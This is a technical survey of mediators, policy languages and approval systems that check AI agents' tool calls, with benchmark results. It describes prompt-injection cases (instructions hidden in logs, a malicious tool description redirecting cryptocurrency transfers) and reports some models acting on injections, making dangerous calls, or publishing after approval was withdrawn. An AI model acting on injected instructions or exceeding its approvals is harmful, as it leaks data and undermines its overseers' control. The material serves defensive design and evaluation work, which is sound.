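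The connector identifies the call as "list" on the collection of issues. The owner permits listing and the agent's rules don't forbid it, so the call is permitted. The agent won't get comments because the owner's rules don't include them, even though the agent's rules do.

Without the brackets in the final query, Jira would apply "and" before "or" and return disk reports from every project. If a connector can't reliably join conditions in a service's query language, it has to deny the call.

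When the reply arrives, the mediator checks each complete issue against the filters and drops any that don't match. It does this before removing fields because a filter may need a field that the agent isn't allowed to receive, such as the project. It also enforces the limit of 100 again in case Jira ignored it. Next, it removes the forbidden fields and masks anything in the descriptions that matches a password pattern, though a password in an unusual form could get through. Finally, it cleans up the information returned with the results, such as error messages and totals, which could reveal how many issues it withheld.

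The narrower query can return issues that the original would have missed. Jira might have filled the original query's first 500 results with other teams' reports, whereas all 100 results now go to billing issues. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the owner's policy already allowed the agent to read those issues.

### Who should write the rules?

On the full server, the operations team knows which logs it can spare, the billing team knows which ones contain customers' data, and the agent's builder knows what the task requires. In Millstone and colleagues' design, the data's owner sets the limit on what the agent may do, and the builder can only tighten it. This is sensible because the builder mainly wants to get the task done, while the owner bears most of the loss if data leaks. If the machine and the data have different owners, each should be able to refuse an action.

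AgentCore also separates the rules from the agent's code. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) presents this as a way for security, compliance and operations teams to set rules without changing the agent. These teams may not know which calls a task requires, and could block legitimate work without the builder's help.

The container company Docker gives the organisation the last word in its sandboxes for agents. According to Docker's *Organization policies*, an organisation-wide ban overrides a team's permission, and the sandbox doesn't give the user the option to approve the blocked request. Docker's *Local policy* adds that a developer's own rules can be inactive, in which case even a local "deny" has no effect. In OBPE, a builder's stricter rule always applies. OBPE's approach seems better for agents, since an organisation rarely has a reason to stop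 someone from giving an agent less access.

A language model can draft the rules too. In AgentCore, an administrator describes a rule in ordinary language and a model translates it into Cedar. The service then checks that the tools and arguments in the draft exist, and runs an automated analysis to find logical errors for the model to correct. The owner still has to approve the result.

### What automated analysis can find

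Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests, so an analysis program can turn a policy into a mathematical formula and reason about every possible request at once. AWS gives examples of what this can find:

- A rule that never applies. It requires a customer's tier to be both gold and platinum, because the author wrote "and" instead of "or".
- A rule that always applies. It allows a discount if the order is for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100.
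- A rule that another one cancels. It permits gold customers' refunds under $100, but a separate rule forbids gold and platinum customers' refunds under $500.

The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, a discount rule excludes limited-edition products. Someone narrows the exclusion to orders of more than 200 limited-edition items. The added condition makes the policy look stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items, which didn't qualify under the old version, now gets the discount. A reviewer could easily miss that the new version is more permissive, but the analysis reports it, so it makes sense to run the comparison on every change.

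Analysing the rules alone cannot establish whether they match what the organisation meant. In the gateway article in InfoQ, for example, the text allows changes from Monday to Friday between 09:00 and 17:00 UTC, but the code checks the hour in New York. In July, the code would allow a change at 20:00 UTC, three hours after the stated window closes, and refuse one at 10:00. An analyser would not flag this because the code is consistent. Someone has to compare the code with the text or test it with a few sample times.

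Cedar's analysis also covers only the decision to permit or forbid. It would treat two OBPE policies as equal if they permitted the same calls but returned different fields. It doesn't cover Dogwood's history conditions either, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. Help Net Security reports that Brooker acknowledges Dogwood rules can look hard to read and write, and recommends coding agents for the job. An owner who follows this advice gets a draft that is hard to read and can't be checked by the analysis.

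The best remedy is probably to test such rules on sequences of actions. For most of its sample rules, AWS's guide lists a few sequences and the decision each should get. An owner can write a similar list before seeing the draft, then test the draft against it. AgentCore can also log a history rule's decisions without enforcing them, much like OpenShell's audit mode.

### Fixed rules or a model's judgement?

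Brooker argues for fixed rules outside the agent. An agent is useful because it can solve problems in ways nobody planned, and restricting how it thinks gives up some of that usefulness. Limiting only its actions leaves its reasoning free. Fixed rules also produce the same decision for the same request and history, so the owner can test them in advance and an auditor can reproduce a decision later. Even a persuasive injected instruction can't change the result of checking whether a refund is under $500.

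But the owner has to anticipate what could go wrong. Anthropic reports that more capable models are better at getting around restrictions "nobody thought to write down". Denying by default blocks actions that nobody listed, but harm can also come from permitted actions taken in an unexpected combination or at the wrong time.

Errico argues that a mediator also has to judge whether an action fits what the user asked for. Deleting database records is the right action if the user said "clean up my test data", even though it looks dangerous. An agent's job may include reading customers' details and sending email, but sending those details to an outside address is a leak. Errico's specification therefore has the mediator always block some actions, such as deleting a production database, and judge others in context. The mediator can refuse an action that the policy permits, allow one that the policy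 denies by default, or suspend one when the context is unclear, such as when an agent starts replacing credentials outside the usual maintenance period.

Rules about the agent's earlier actions settle part of this dispute. A Dogwood rule can block outside email after the agent has read customers' details, without a model, but it would also block the reply that a customer is waiting for. A model that has the user's request could distinguish that reply from a leak, although a well-written injection might cause it to make the wrong choice. Similarly, a fixed rule can check whether a log is compressed and 40 days old, but not whether the engineer asked for a clean-up or only a diagnosis.

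When fixed rules and a model work together, the most important choice is whether the model can override the rules' refusals or only add its own. If it can override them, an attacker who fools the model can get an action approved that the rules would have blocked. The model should therefore only narrow access, like the agent's rules in OBPE, so that fooling it gains an attacker nothing beyond what the fixed rules already allow. When an action needs an exception, the mediator can hold it for a person to decide. The drawbacks are that the fixed rules must be broad enough for every legitimate task and the model will sometimes block useful work.

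A rule in AWS's guide permits a transfer only if the day's total stays under $60,000, an automated content check finds no account number in the request, and the caller isn't in a blocked group. If the content check misses an account number, the spending limit still applies.

Little evidence compares the two approaches directly. Millstone and colleagues found that OBPE prevented far more failures than a model that reviewed the agent's messages. But that model reviewed them only after the tools had run, so the result mostly shows the value of checking early.

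### When the translation is wrong

A policy applies to named actions, and some program has to produce those names from the agent's request. If that program misnames an action, a correct rule may not stop it. The InfoQ gateway refuses plans that destroy infrastructure, but it recognises them only by a file name ending in "-destroy.plan". If someone registers a plan called "resize.plan" that deletes the old disk before copying its contents, the gateway treats it as an ordinary change and doesn't apply the rule.

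Millstone and colleagues had a similar fault in their tests. In 116 of the main runs, the simulated service failed to process the combined query properly and fell back to a different one. In 65 of these, the fallback broadened a filter. The policy engine had made the right decision, but the service didn't run the query that the decision required.

The mediator also has to translate the tool's reply, often without a declared structure to work from. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers, in which only 234 tools declared the structure of their output. For the rest, whoever sets up the mediator has to describe the output by hand and update the description when the tool changes. If a new version of a tool renames "email" to "contact", a filter that removes only "email" will let the address through, while a filter that keeps only listed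 fields would drop the renamed field.

Millstone and colleagues recommend treating these descriptions as part of the system's security, with a named owner and a review whenever a service changes. The connector should refuse any operation it doesn't recognise. The owner should also test the translation and the policy together by sending a forbidden request in several forms and checking what the service did, since the mediator's log may contain the same mistaken name.

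## What must the runner verify before it acts?

Suppose the policy owner wants a compressed copy of last night's log in the company's evidence archive before anyone deletes the original. The policy lets the agent upload that copy once someone approves it. The agent prepares the upload and gets the approval, but several minutes may pass before the runner on the server receives the request. By then, the file, the policy or the approval may have changed. Before it acts, the runner has to establish:

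1. Who is asking. Otherwise, anyone who can put text in front of the agent can claim to be the engineer.
2. Exactly which action they want. Otherwise, approval for one upload could cover a different file or destination.
3. Which version of the policy the approval relied on. Otherwise, an action approved yesterday could still run after the owner has banned it.
4. Whether the approval and the facts behind it still hold. Otherwise, the runner could act on an approval that the engineer has withdrawn.
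5. Whether anyone has already used the approval. Otherwise, ten copies of one message could produce ten uploads.
6. Whether any budget remains. Otherwise, many small permitted actions could add up to more than the owner agreed to.

The runner should mark an approval as used only after every other check has passed. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for agents' tool calls that works this way. If the gate marked approvals as used earlier, an attacker could waste the engineer's approvals by attaching them to requests that were certain to fail.

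### Who is asking

The runner can't take the caller's identity from the request, because the agent writes the request. Kodathala's gateway instead checks which person sent the agent its latest message. Each user has a secret key, which the gateway also holds but the agent doesn't. When the user sends a message, their software uses the key to compute a signature over five fields:

- the user's identifier
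- the session's identifier
- a hash of the message's content
- a nonce, which is a random value accepted only once
- the time

The gateway first checks that the message's timestamp is within a set window, 300 seconds by default. It then computes the signature itself and compares it with the one in the message. Finally, it tries to add the nonce to a shared store in a single step that fails if the nonce is already there, so two copies of a message that arrive together can't both succeed. This stops someone who captured a message from resending it before the window closes. Because the gateway rejects messages outside the window, it doesn't have to remember every nonce forever.

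The first verified message ties the session to its user, and the gateway rejects messages from anyone else in that session. The latest verified message stays active for a limited time, and every tool call must include that message's identifier.

Kodathala tested this check on nine cases adapted from a study of real agents' failures. A policy that checked only the arguments of each call blocked four, while the full gateway blocked all nine. The other five were impersonation cases, in which a stranger used a tool that the owner is allowed to use. A rule based only on arguments has to allow the tool for both of them or for neither.

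One message can support many tool calls, so its nonce doesn't stop the agent from making the same call twice. Preventing repeated calls requires a nonce for each action. Because the key is shared, the gateway could have computed the signature itself, so an outsider can't use the signature to prove that the user wrote the message.

### Exactly which action

The approval service and the runner also have to agree on what the action is. These two requests mean the same thing but contain different bytes:

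```
{"action": "upload", "to": "evidence-archive"}
{"to":"evidence-archive","action":"upload"}
```

A canonical action removes such differences by putting every request into one fixed form, for instance with field names in alphabetical order and no extra spaces. Each side then computes a digest, or hash, of that form. If the digests match, both sides have the same description of the action. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) uses RFC 8785, a published standard for the fixed form, in a system that ties each approval to its eventual effect.

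The description may still leave out something important. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals in three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The developers have since fixed the faults. In 12 of the advisories, nothing changed after the approval, but the product ran something that the approval didn't cover. One product showed the user a command without its hidden arguments. In other cases, an approved command ran in a different folder, on a different machine or with different environment settings. If the canonical action omits the folder, the digest will match whichever folder the command runs in.

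Zhu and Wang reduce this risk by requiring every canonical action to include ten fields, such as the recipient, quantity, purpose and class of data, even if some are empty. They also tie each approval to one route, so an agent that prepared an action in a graphical dialog can't use that approval on the command line, where default settings may differ. If it tries, the mediator cancels the approval and the agent has to prepare the action again.

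For the log, the canonical action should include a digest of the file's contents as well as its name. Many servers rename their logs every night, so "debug.log.1" can be a different file tomorrow.

### The gap between checking and using

In the other five advisories, something changed between the approval and the action. In one, an approval covered the command "sh ./script.sh". Someone then rewrote the script, and the approved command ran the new version. In another, an action waiting in a queue ran after the operator had tightened the policy. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

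Agents tend to widen the gap between reading a fact and acting on it, because the model may spend a while reasoning in between. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes combining the two steps into one tool so that the model has no turn between them, rewriting prompts, and monitoring for risky pairs of tools. According to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), these measures together cut the share of agents' runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8% on 66 tasks. Two-thirds of the flaws remained, so changing how the agent works is not enough.

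Santos-Grueiro instead checks the approval in the same indivisible step that makes the effect permanent. One test used agents that fixed software bugs and then published the result. In 12 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the owner withdrew approval for production after the agent had read it, without telling the agent. All 12 changes went to production when the publishing service checked only that the code repository was in the expected state, but none did when it also checked the approval in the same step. In 11 of the 12 runs, the agent then published to a test environment, for which it had separate permission.

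The agents weren't ignoring the rules. In another of Santos-Grueiro's studies, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 tasks without valid authority when nobody told it about a change, but only one when it received a notice. But a company can't rely on a notice arriving in time, so the service still has to check.

The runner can also make a mistake by checking each fact separately. Suppose someone gives approval 3 for a change to a support ticket at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the new version, then withdraws that approval. Separate checks would still pass, because approval 3 is live and approval 4's evidence matches version 8, although nobody currently approves the change to version 8. Santos-Grueiro's system therefore requires all the evidence to belong to the same approval.

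When the approval service and the target are separate systems, checking the approval and performing the write can't be one indivisible step. Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a single-use reservation that expires and covers only the exact action. The target uses up the reservation in the same step as the write. A reservation can remain valid after the approval is withdrawn, but only until it expires. If it lasts 60 seconds and each system's clock is accurate to within a second, the target can act at most 62 seconds after the service issued it. A shorter lifetime shortens this period but makes more legitimate actions fail because they arrive late.

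### ZeroGate: one pass for one action

Wang (2026), in *ZeroGate*, brings most of these checks together in one design. The September 2026 report has a single author, from the company Ond Holdings. The design works as follows:

1. An approval service reviews one exact action and signs a pass for it. The pass contains the canonical action and its digest, the agent and session, the policy version, a period of validity, a nonce and a budget.
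2. When it is time to act, the runner rebuilds the canonical action from the request it is about to send, including a new digest of the contents. Copying the digest from the pass would be useless, because it would always match.
3. The runner opens a database transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. Inside the transaction, it checks the signature and every condition in the pass. If they all hold, it marks the nonce as used, updates the budget and writes a receipt that records the decision.
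4. The runner sends the request only after the database has saved the transaction.

Putting these changes in one transaction prevents two requests from passing the same check at once. Wang started eight processes that all tried to use one pass, and only one succeeded. In another test, eight processes had different passes but shared a limit of three actions, and exactly three succeeded. If the runner can't save the transaction, it refuses the action. The nonce may already be used by then, so a legitimate action may need a new pass.

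A small mistake in the order of the steps can matter. Wang's earlier version read the clock before waiting for its turn to use the database, so it could still accept a pass that expired during the wait. Wang changed it to read the clock after the wait, then repeated the main experiments.

Wang also removed individual checks from a test policy to see what each one stopped. The full policy refused all 1,360 test requests that it should have refused. Without the check on the exact action, it let 140 of them through, and without the checks on whether the policy and facts were current, it let 240 through. Wang wrote both the policy and the requests, so these numbers reflect how many requests Wang wrote for each check, not how often such requests occur in practice.

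#### What the design guarantees

Wang's main claim is that using a pass doesn't weaken the policy. If the runner admits an action, a fresh review at that moment would have allowed it too. In simplified notation:

Admit(P, a, t) ⟹ Review(a, w, s) = execute

P is the pass, a is the action, and t is the time of the runner's check. w is the state of the world at that time, and s is the runner's own record just before it uses up the pass.

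The proof splits a fresh review into the part that the approval service settled when it signed the pass and the part that the runner checks at the end. If the action and the relevant facts have not changed, the service's judgement still holds. The runner has just checked the rest, so a fresh review would allow the action. The converse does not hold, because the runner may refuse an action that a fresh review would allow, for example when the pass has expired.

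The claim depends on six conditions. Most of the counterexamples below adapt Wang's own to the log upload.

| Condition | How the claim fails without it |
|---|---|
| The approval service judges correctly, and nobody can forge its signature | A fault makes the service sign an upload to a public folder, which a correct review would refuse |
| The pass covers every fact that affects the decision | The owner has frozen all uploads during an investigation, but the pass has no field for a freeze |
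| The runner describes the real request and sends exactly that request | The runner computes the digest from one file and sends another |
| The facts are current | The owner has withdrawn the agent's access, but the runner's local copy still matches the pass |
| The runner's remaining checks are sound | The runner's clock is ten minutes slow, so it accepts an expired pass |
| A single lasting record shows which passes have been used | Two sites keep separate records, and each accepts a copy of the same pass |

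ZeroGate compares the pass with a policy version and other settings stored on the runner's own machine, but it has no system for keeping that copy up to date. A company would have to add one, or accept that a withdrawn permission may keep working until the pass expires. The storage service in Wang's tests also accepts a receipt from any caller without checking it against the runner's database. A program that had the service's credential could therefore make up a receipt and skip the runner, so the agent must never hold that credential.

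#### A shorter last step but a longer workflow

An approval service can issue a pass before the action is due, which leaves less to do at the last moment. Wang measured the effect on 4,800 writes of small files to Microsoft's Azure storage. The runner requested approval for half of the writes when it was ready to send the file, and had obtained approval in advance for the rest. Both halves used the same approval service and checks.

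| Writes in progress at once | Final step, approval on demand | Final step, approval in advance | Whole workflow, approval on demand | Whole workflow, approval in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 ms | 11 ms | 53 ms | 4,257 ms |
| 8 | 45 ms | 10 ms | 131 ms | 1,577 ms |
| 32 | 334 ms | 10 ms | 484 ms | 2,013 ms |

The figures for the final step are the times within which 95% of writes got permission to proceed. The figures for the whole workflow are average times from the start of the approval until the service had verified the stored file. All 4,800 writes succeeded, and copies that Wang downloaded separately matched the approved contents.

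Advance approval shortened the final step by 55% to 97%, but the whole workflow took between 4 and 80 times as long. Most of the extra time was spent waiting, because no write was sent until all 160 in the batch had been approved. The delay matters little if the file has to be held anyway, as with a report scheduled for release at noon. An agent investigating a full disk can rarely choose its next action early enough to benefit.

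### One pass, three problems

Suppose the approval service issues this pass for the log. The details are invented:

```
pass:         P-17
agent:        disk-helper, session 52
action:       upload
file:         billing-debug.gz, 6.2 GB, digest 9f3a...
destination:  evidence-archive/billing
policy:       version 12
valid:        10:00 to 10:05
nonce:        7c41
budget:       1 of the 3 uploads allowed today
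```

If the runner receives the request at 10:01 and everything matches, it marks nonce 7c41 as used, changes the day's count from 0 to 1 and writes a receipt, all in one transaction. Then it starts the upload.

Now suppose injected text leads the agent to change the destination to "public-share/billing". The runner rebuilds the canonical action and gets a different digest from the one in the pass, so it refuses. The nonce is still unused and the count is still 0, so the agent can use the pass for the original upload until 10:05.

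The company may also have a standby server with its own runner and its own database. If a copy of the pass reaches both servers, the main runner admits it at 10:01 and marks the nonce as used. The standby runner has no record of nonce 7c41, so it admits the copy at 10:02 and the upload happens twice. The runners also track the budget separately, so with enough passes the agent could make three uploads through each, or six in a day. To prevent this, the runners need a shared record, or each pass must name the one runner that may accept it. If passes name a runner, the company also needs a safe way to transfer unused passes when that runner's machine fails.

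A crash causes the opposite problem. Suppose the main runner saves its transaction at 10:01 and loses power a second later, before the upload starts. When it restarts, its database contains a used nonce, a count of 1 and a receipt, but the archive has no file. If the agent presents the pass again, the runner refuses it as a repeat.

Wang tested this case by stopping the process at that point. The nonce and receipt survived, and the runner rejected a second attempt. Wang's test program then finished the job from a saved copy of the original request. ZeroGate has no component that finishes interrupted jobs automatically. Its storage service also rejects an expired pass, so the company in the example would need a new approval after 10:05.

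### Why a runner can't promise "exactly once"

If the power had failed a few minutes later, the upload might have finished before the runner recorded the result. The runner's database would look the same as if the upload had never started, so the runner would risk repeating the upload if it tried again and never completing it if it didn't. A better database wouldn't solve this, because its transactions can't include a change at another company's service.

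To repeat an action safely, the runner needs help from the service that receives the request. In Wang's tests, the runner sends its request to a separate storage service, which has Azure create a file only if no file with that name exists. If one does, the storage service compares its contents with the approved digest. This makes it safe to repeat an upload, but many other actions lack this safeguard.

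Tong and colleagues give the example of a user who approves one reimbursement email. The email service sends it, but the confirmation gets lost. If the agent's software tries again, the recipient may get two emails. Getting a new approval doesn't prevent this, because the original request may only be delayed and could still go through.

In their system, the approval remains in use while the outcome is unknown. The system asks the service what happened. It permits a replacement only after the service confirms that the original had no effect and blocks it from taking effect later. For this, the service has to:

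- give each attempt a permanent identifier
- offer a way to cancel an attempt, so that either the cancellation or the action succeeds, but never both
- report the final result reliably
- keep that result for as long as a late request might arrive

Tong and colleagues tested this with the payment company Stripe and the email service Resend. They cancelled and replaced 40 actions across the two services, and no action happened twice. In another 30 tests, they sent Stripe a confirmation and a cancellation for the same payment at the same time. The cancellation won every time, so these tests didn't cover a payment that completes just before the cancellation arrives. If a service doesn't offer these features, their system never retries automatically, and someone has to find out what happened.

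The system in *From Evidence to Effect* (2026) also depends on the receiving service. It uses up the approval while reserving a fixed key for the action, and the service accepts at most one action per key. Zhu and Wang's mediator reports an unknown outcome as "indeterminate", which is safer than reporting a failure because an agent that believes its upload failed will probably try again.

### What a person's approval has to cover

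When a policy requires a person's approval, the person must be able to review the complete held request, and the runner must later send exactly that request. If the engineer's screen shows "upload billing-debug.gz" without the destination, the engineer can't tell whether the file is going to the evidence archive or a public folder.

Millstone and colleagues report that their production system ties each approval to a digest of the held request, the person who decided and the policy version, and then sends only that request, unchanged. The simpler prototype they released stores the method, path, body, agent and policy version, but not the query parameters or headers. On some services, a query parameter determines whether a deletion covers one folder or everything inside it, so an approval tied to the prototype's record could cover more than the person meant. The prototype avoids this problem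 because it never sends held requests, but anyone who extends it to send them would have to store the query parameters and headers too.

Zhang and colleagues' gate ties each approval to one session and to a digest of the exact tool call. The approval also has an expiry time and a limited number of uses. The gate accepts only an approval event from the harness, such as the user clicking "allow once", so a sentence in a document or an earlier conversation can't create an approval.

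Common agent software is often less strict. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, matches approvals to waiting tool calls by their position in a list. When the tool runs, neither LangChain nor OpenHands, the software in the publishing test, rechecks whether the approval is still valid. The OpenAI Agents SDK does look up the decision at that point, using the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments.

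When Tong and colleagues allowed only actions that exactly matched an approved list, agents' completion rate on harmless tasks fell by 35 to 44 percentage points. People also tire of approving every step. An engineer would rather approve the deletion of up to 20 compressed logs in one folder than answer 20 requests. The runner can support this if it has a rule for which files qualify and a count of the deletions so far. The engineer then has to judge the rule, because the request no longer lists the individual files.

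### Passing authority to another agent

Agents often give parts of a task to other agents. For example, the disk agent might start a helper to search the logs for errors. If the helper gets all of the disk agent's permissions, an instruction injected into a log line could make it delete files, even though its task doesn't require permission to do that.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a system in which authority can only shrink as it passes from one agent to the next. The system computes the helper's permissions itself, from those of the disk agent and those that the helper's role allows:

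| | Disk agent | Helper's role | Helper receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Billing logs, web logs | Billing logs, settings | Billing logs |
| Actions | Read, delete, upload | Read, upload, email | Read, upload |
| Data | Internal, customer | Internal | Internal |
| Forbidden combinations | Delete with upload | Read with email | Both |

The helper gets only the resources, actions and data that appear in both columns, but it gets the forbidden combinations from either. If each set of permissions S consists of resources R, actions A, data classes D and forbidden combinations X, the rule is:

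S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Budgets must also shrink when an agent delegates to a helper. In Muruaga's system, each resource has a rating from 0 to 1 for the damage an action on it could do, and an agent can act only on resources whose rating fits within its remaining budget. Muruaga proves that a helper can never affect a resource that the agent above it couldn't.

The proof requires the helper's budget to count what the disk agent has already spent. Suppose the disk agent started with a budget of 1.0 and has used 0.7, so it can no longer access a database rated 0.9. The helper must also start with 0.7 used, or the disk agent could access the database through the helper.

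Muruaga's result concerns a single chain of agents. If the disk agent starts two helpers, each begins with 0.3 remaining, and together they could use 0.6. To prevent this, the runner has to subtract both helpers' actions from one shared total, which, as with nonces, has to be in a single record that every runner uses.

Each request must also carry the helper's own identity. If the platform labels the helper's requests with the disk agent's name, the runner will apply the disk agent's wider permissions.

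An agent can change while keeping its name, for example when a company moves it to a new model or gives it a new tool. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes that each grant of authority should list the changes under which it stays valid, and that any other change should suspend it. Good performance can earn an agent more freedom, but only up to a fixed limit, because performing well on ordinary tasks doesn't show that it can resist prompt injection. Under this proposal, a new version of the disk agent wouldn't automatically inherit the trust the old one had earned.

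## How much harm does mediation stop, and what does it cost?

Tests of a mediator have to measure both the harm it stops and the work it lets through, because a mediator that refused every action would prevent all the harm an agent could do through it but make the agent useless. Millstone and colleagues measured both for Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), in which an agent's builder can tighten the data owner's rules but never loosen them.

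### The OBPE benchmark

The benchmark has 71 tasks for agents that work with simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, a system for managing IT requests. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Millstone and colleagues tested 17 combinations of model and protection and ran every task three times under each, for a total of 3,621 trials.

A trial counted as a failure if at least one of these things happened:

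- Protected data reached the agent.
- The agent's final answer contained an exact protected value.
- A forbidden change took effect in the simulated system.

A program identified failures from the logs, and language models judged whether the agent had done the work. "Safe and useful" means that the agent did the permitted work without a failure and without revealing a protected fact in other words. The main results, pooled over the four models, were:

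| Outcome | No rules | Six rules in the prompt | The same prompt plus OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the agent | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Requested work completed | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

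The rules in the prompt made the agents reveal less in their answers but had little effect on what data they received, because a model can only decide to withhold a value after receiving it. In many of the failures, the agent received protected data and never repeated it. Counting these cases is reasonable because an injected instruction could later make the agent send the data somewhere. But for an owner who mainly worries about unwanted changes, the more relevant result is the drop from 5.5% to zero, which is much smaller than the drop in all failures.

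Most of the protection came from editing requests and replies. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the rules in the prompt, 38% of trials avoided failure without OBPE. Controls on calls and whole records raised this to 47%. Removing protected fields raised it to 69%, masking values and limiting which fields the agent could change raised it to 89%, and searching the remaining text for credentials raised it to 100%. A mediator that can only allow or refuse calls would have had to refuse many useful ones to protect the same data.

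For 20 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 played an attacker who could rephrase a request after each reply, for up to 15 turns. It caused a failure in 173 of 231 completed conversations without OBPE and in 2 of 227 with OBPE. A second model that only reviewed the agent's messages helped little. On Sonnet, the failure rate was 58.6% with this reviewer and 61.9% with prompt rules alone, and the reviewer required 930 extra model calls.

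### Less work completed, but more of it safely

With OBPE, agents completed less of the requested work, but more of what they completed was safe and useful. Total completion includes work the agent should not have done, so it can fall while safe and useful completion rises. In 100 typical trials with rules only in the prompt, agents complete 79 tasks, 22 of them safe and useful. With OBPE, they complete 61, 59 of them safe and useful.

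Twelve of the 71 tasks asked for something that the policy forbids or holds for approval. Nobody approved the held calls, so the agents completed none of the twelve. They completed 90.0% of trials on the five tasks that OBPE let through unchanged, and 71.7% on the 54 tasks where it narrowed the request or the reply. Together, these give the overall figure:

(5 × 90.0% + 54 × 71.7% + 12 × 0%) / 71 = 60.9%

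Since only five tasks went through unchanged, the benchmark can't establish how often OBPE would get in the way of ordinary work.

In Millstone and colleagues' main estimate, safe and useful completion rose by 21.8 points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2), compared with 36.9 points in the table. The main estimate gives equal weight to each group of similar scenarios, so a scenario with many variants doesn't dominate. By the same method, failures fell by 41.2 points instead of 57.4. The lower figures are the better guide to how OBPE would do on a new kind of task.

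### How often does an agent attempt harm?

OBPE has some benefit even without an attack, because a well-behaved agent may still receive data it shouldn't have. A mediator that only blocks harmful actions is useful only if the agent attempts them, and models differ widely in how often they do.

Kodathala ran 15 models through eight scenarios based on real agents' failures, five times per scenario, and counted an attempt if the model made the dangerous call in any run. Among the 14 models that completed the test, the share of scenarios refused ranged from 38% to 100%. Claude Fable 5 refused them all, while the most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.8, refused half. The aiAuthZ gateway blocked every dangerous call. As Kodathala acknowledges, this follows from the set-up, because the caller was never the owner and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for the owner. The useful finding is that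 the gateway's protection didn't vary with the model.

Another of Kodathala's tests, which is closer to the case of the full disk, hid an instruction to send out data in the middle of a harmless log and then made the log longer. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't follow the instruction when the log was about 500 tokens (word fragments) long, but did at 4,000, 16,000 and 48,000. Five models made 12 attempts in total, and the gateway blocked all of them. The gateway checks only the caller and the action, so the length of the log doesn't affect its decision.

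The strongest models may rarely act on injected instructions. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, Liu (2026) compared unprotected agents with agents behind one of two mediators, a simple gateway or a runtime called HCP that keeps a record of every task. The tests used AgentDojo, a public benchmark that plants injections in simulated email, travel, banking and messaging services. Injected text reached GPT-6.1 Sol in 141 of 144 sessions, and the model never acted on it. DeepSeek V4 Pro achieved four of the attacker's goals when unprotected, including transferring money and posting a secret on a web page. It made ten calls towards such goals when behind the mediators, which blocked all ten.

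Liu then tested three more models against an attacker that revised its message if the first attempt failed. None of the models attempted the attacker's goal in any of the 209 sessions with a clear result. But AgentDojo's tasks are public, so the models may have been trained on them, and real attackers keep looking for inputs that work. An owner whose agent runs on a strong model will probably still see fewer blocks than these benchmarks' totals suggest.

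### Legitimate work that gets refused

A mediator can refuse legitimate work even when nobody is attacking. Kodathala ran AgentDojo's banking tasks through a gateway with a rule that money may go only to known payees. The gateway blocked all seven harmful calls that two models made, including payments to the attacker's account and two password changes. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and task completion without an attack fell from 100% to 80% for both models. None of the attacks had achieved its goal without the gateway, so the gateway could not reduce the number of successful attacks on this test.

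In Liu's follow-up study, unprotected agents completed 68 of 69 tasks that contained no injection, compared with 60 of 68 behind the gateway and 59 of 67 behind HCP. The mediators allowed only the changes in AgentDojo's reference solution. Across both studies, they refused 241 writes, of which 219 differed from the reference in substance and only one would have had the same effect, so more flexible handling of formats would not have helped. However, a user may still accept a change that differs from the reference, such as a slightly different title for a calendar event.

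Rules about where data came from can also block harmless work. Zhang and colleagues' gate, AGATE, compares what an agent sends or writes with what it read earlier. AGATE refused at least one action in six of 11 harmless file tasks. Five of the eight refusals happened because the agent was reusing text as its task required. Zhang and colleagues counted refusals, not failed tasks, so some of these agents may still have finished.

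### Harm from permitted actions

Even a perfectly enforced policy leaves some harm possible. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) tested a system that runs each MCP server in its own container. A manifest, modelled on Android's app permissions, lists the kinds of resources the server may use, and the user then approves particular folders and addresses. The paper appeared at FSE, a peer-reviewed software engineering conference.

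The researchers tested AgentBound against one malicious server of their own, four from a public dataset and ten from a public security challenge. It blocked nine attacks, including one in which a maps server tried to contact an unlisted address. It couldn't block attacks that stayed within the granted permissions. In one, a server that tells the time had a tool description instructing the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers. The agent would make those transfers through a different, legitimate server that had permission to make them. In another, the attacker misused a database that the server needed for its normal work.

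Harm can also come from a sequence of permitted steps. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an accounting agent that reads payroll data, a finance agent that uses it in a budget report and a sales agent that sends the report to a customer. Each agent does its job, but together they send private payroll data outside the company. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a maintenance guide asks the agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into an internet address record. The value is actually the server's credential, and whoever controls the address can read it.

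Liu compared ways of stopping such leaks on real MCP servers, using fixed sequences of calls instead of a model. A session budget restricts what the agent may send after it has read a secret. A handle is a reference that lets the agent pass data to a tool without reading the data.

| Sequence | Rules for each call | Session budget | Handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a secret to a public but permitted destination | Leaks | Blocked | Blocked |
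| Read a secret, then send an unrelated note | Works | Refused | Works |
| Copy a secret to a permitted private file | Works | Refused | Works |
| Send a secret that the agent already knows | Leaks | Blocked | Leaks |
| Copy a secret with a missing or wrong label | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |

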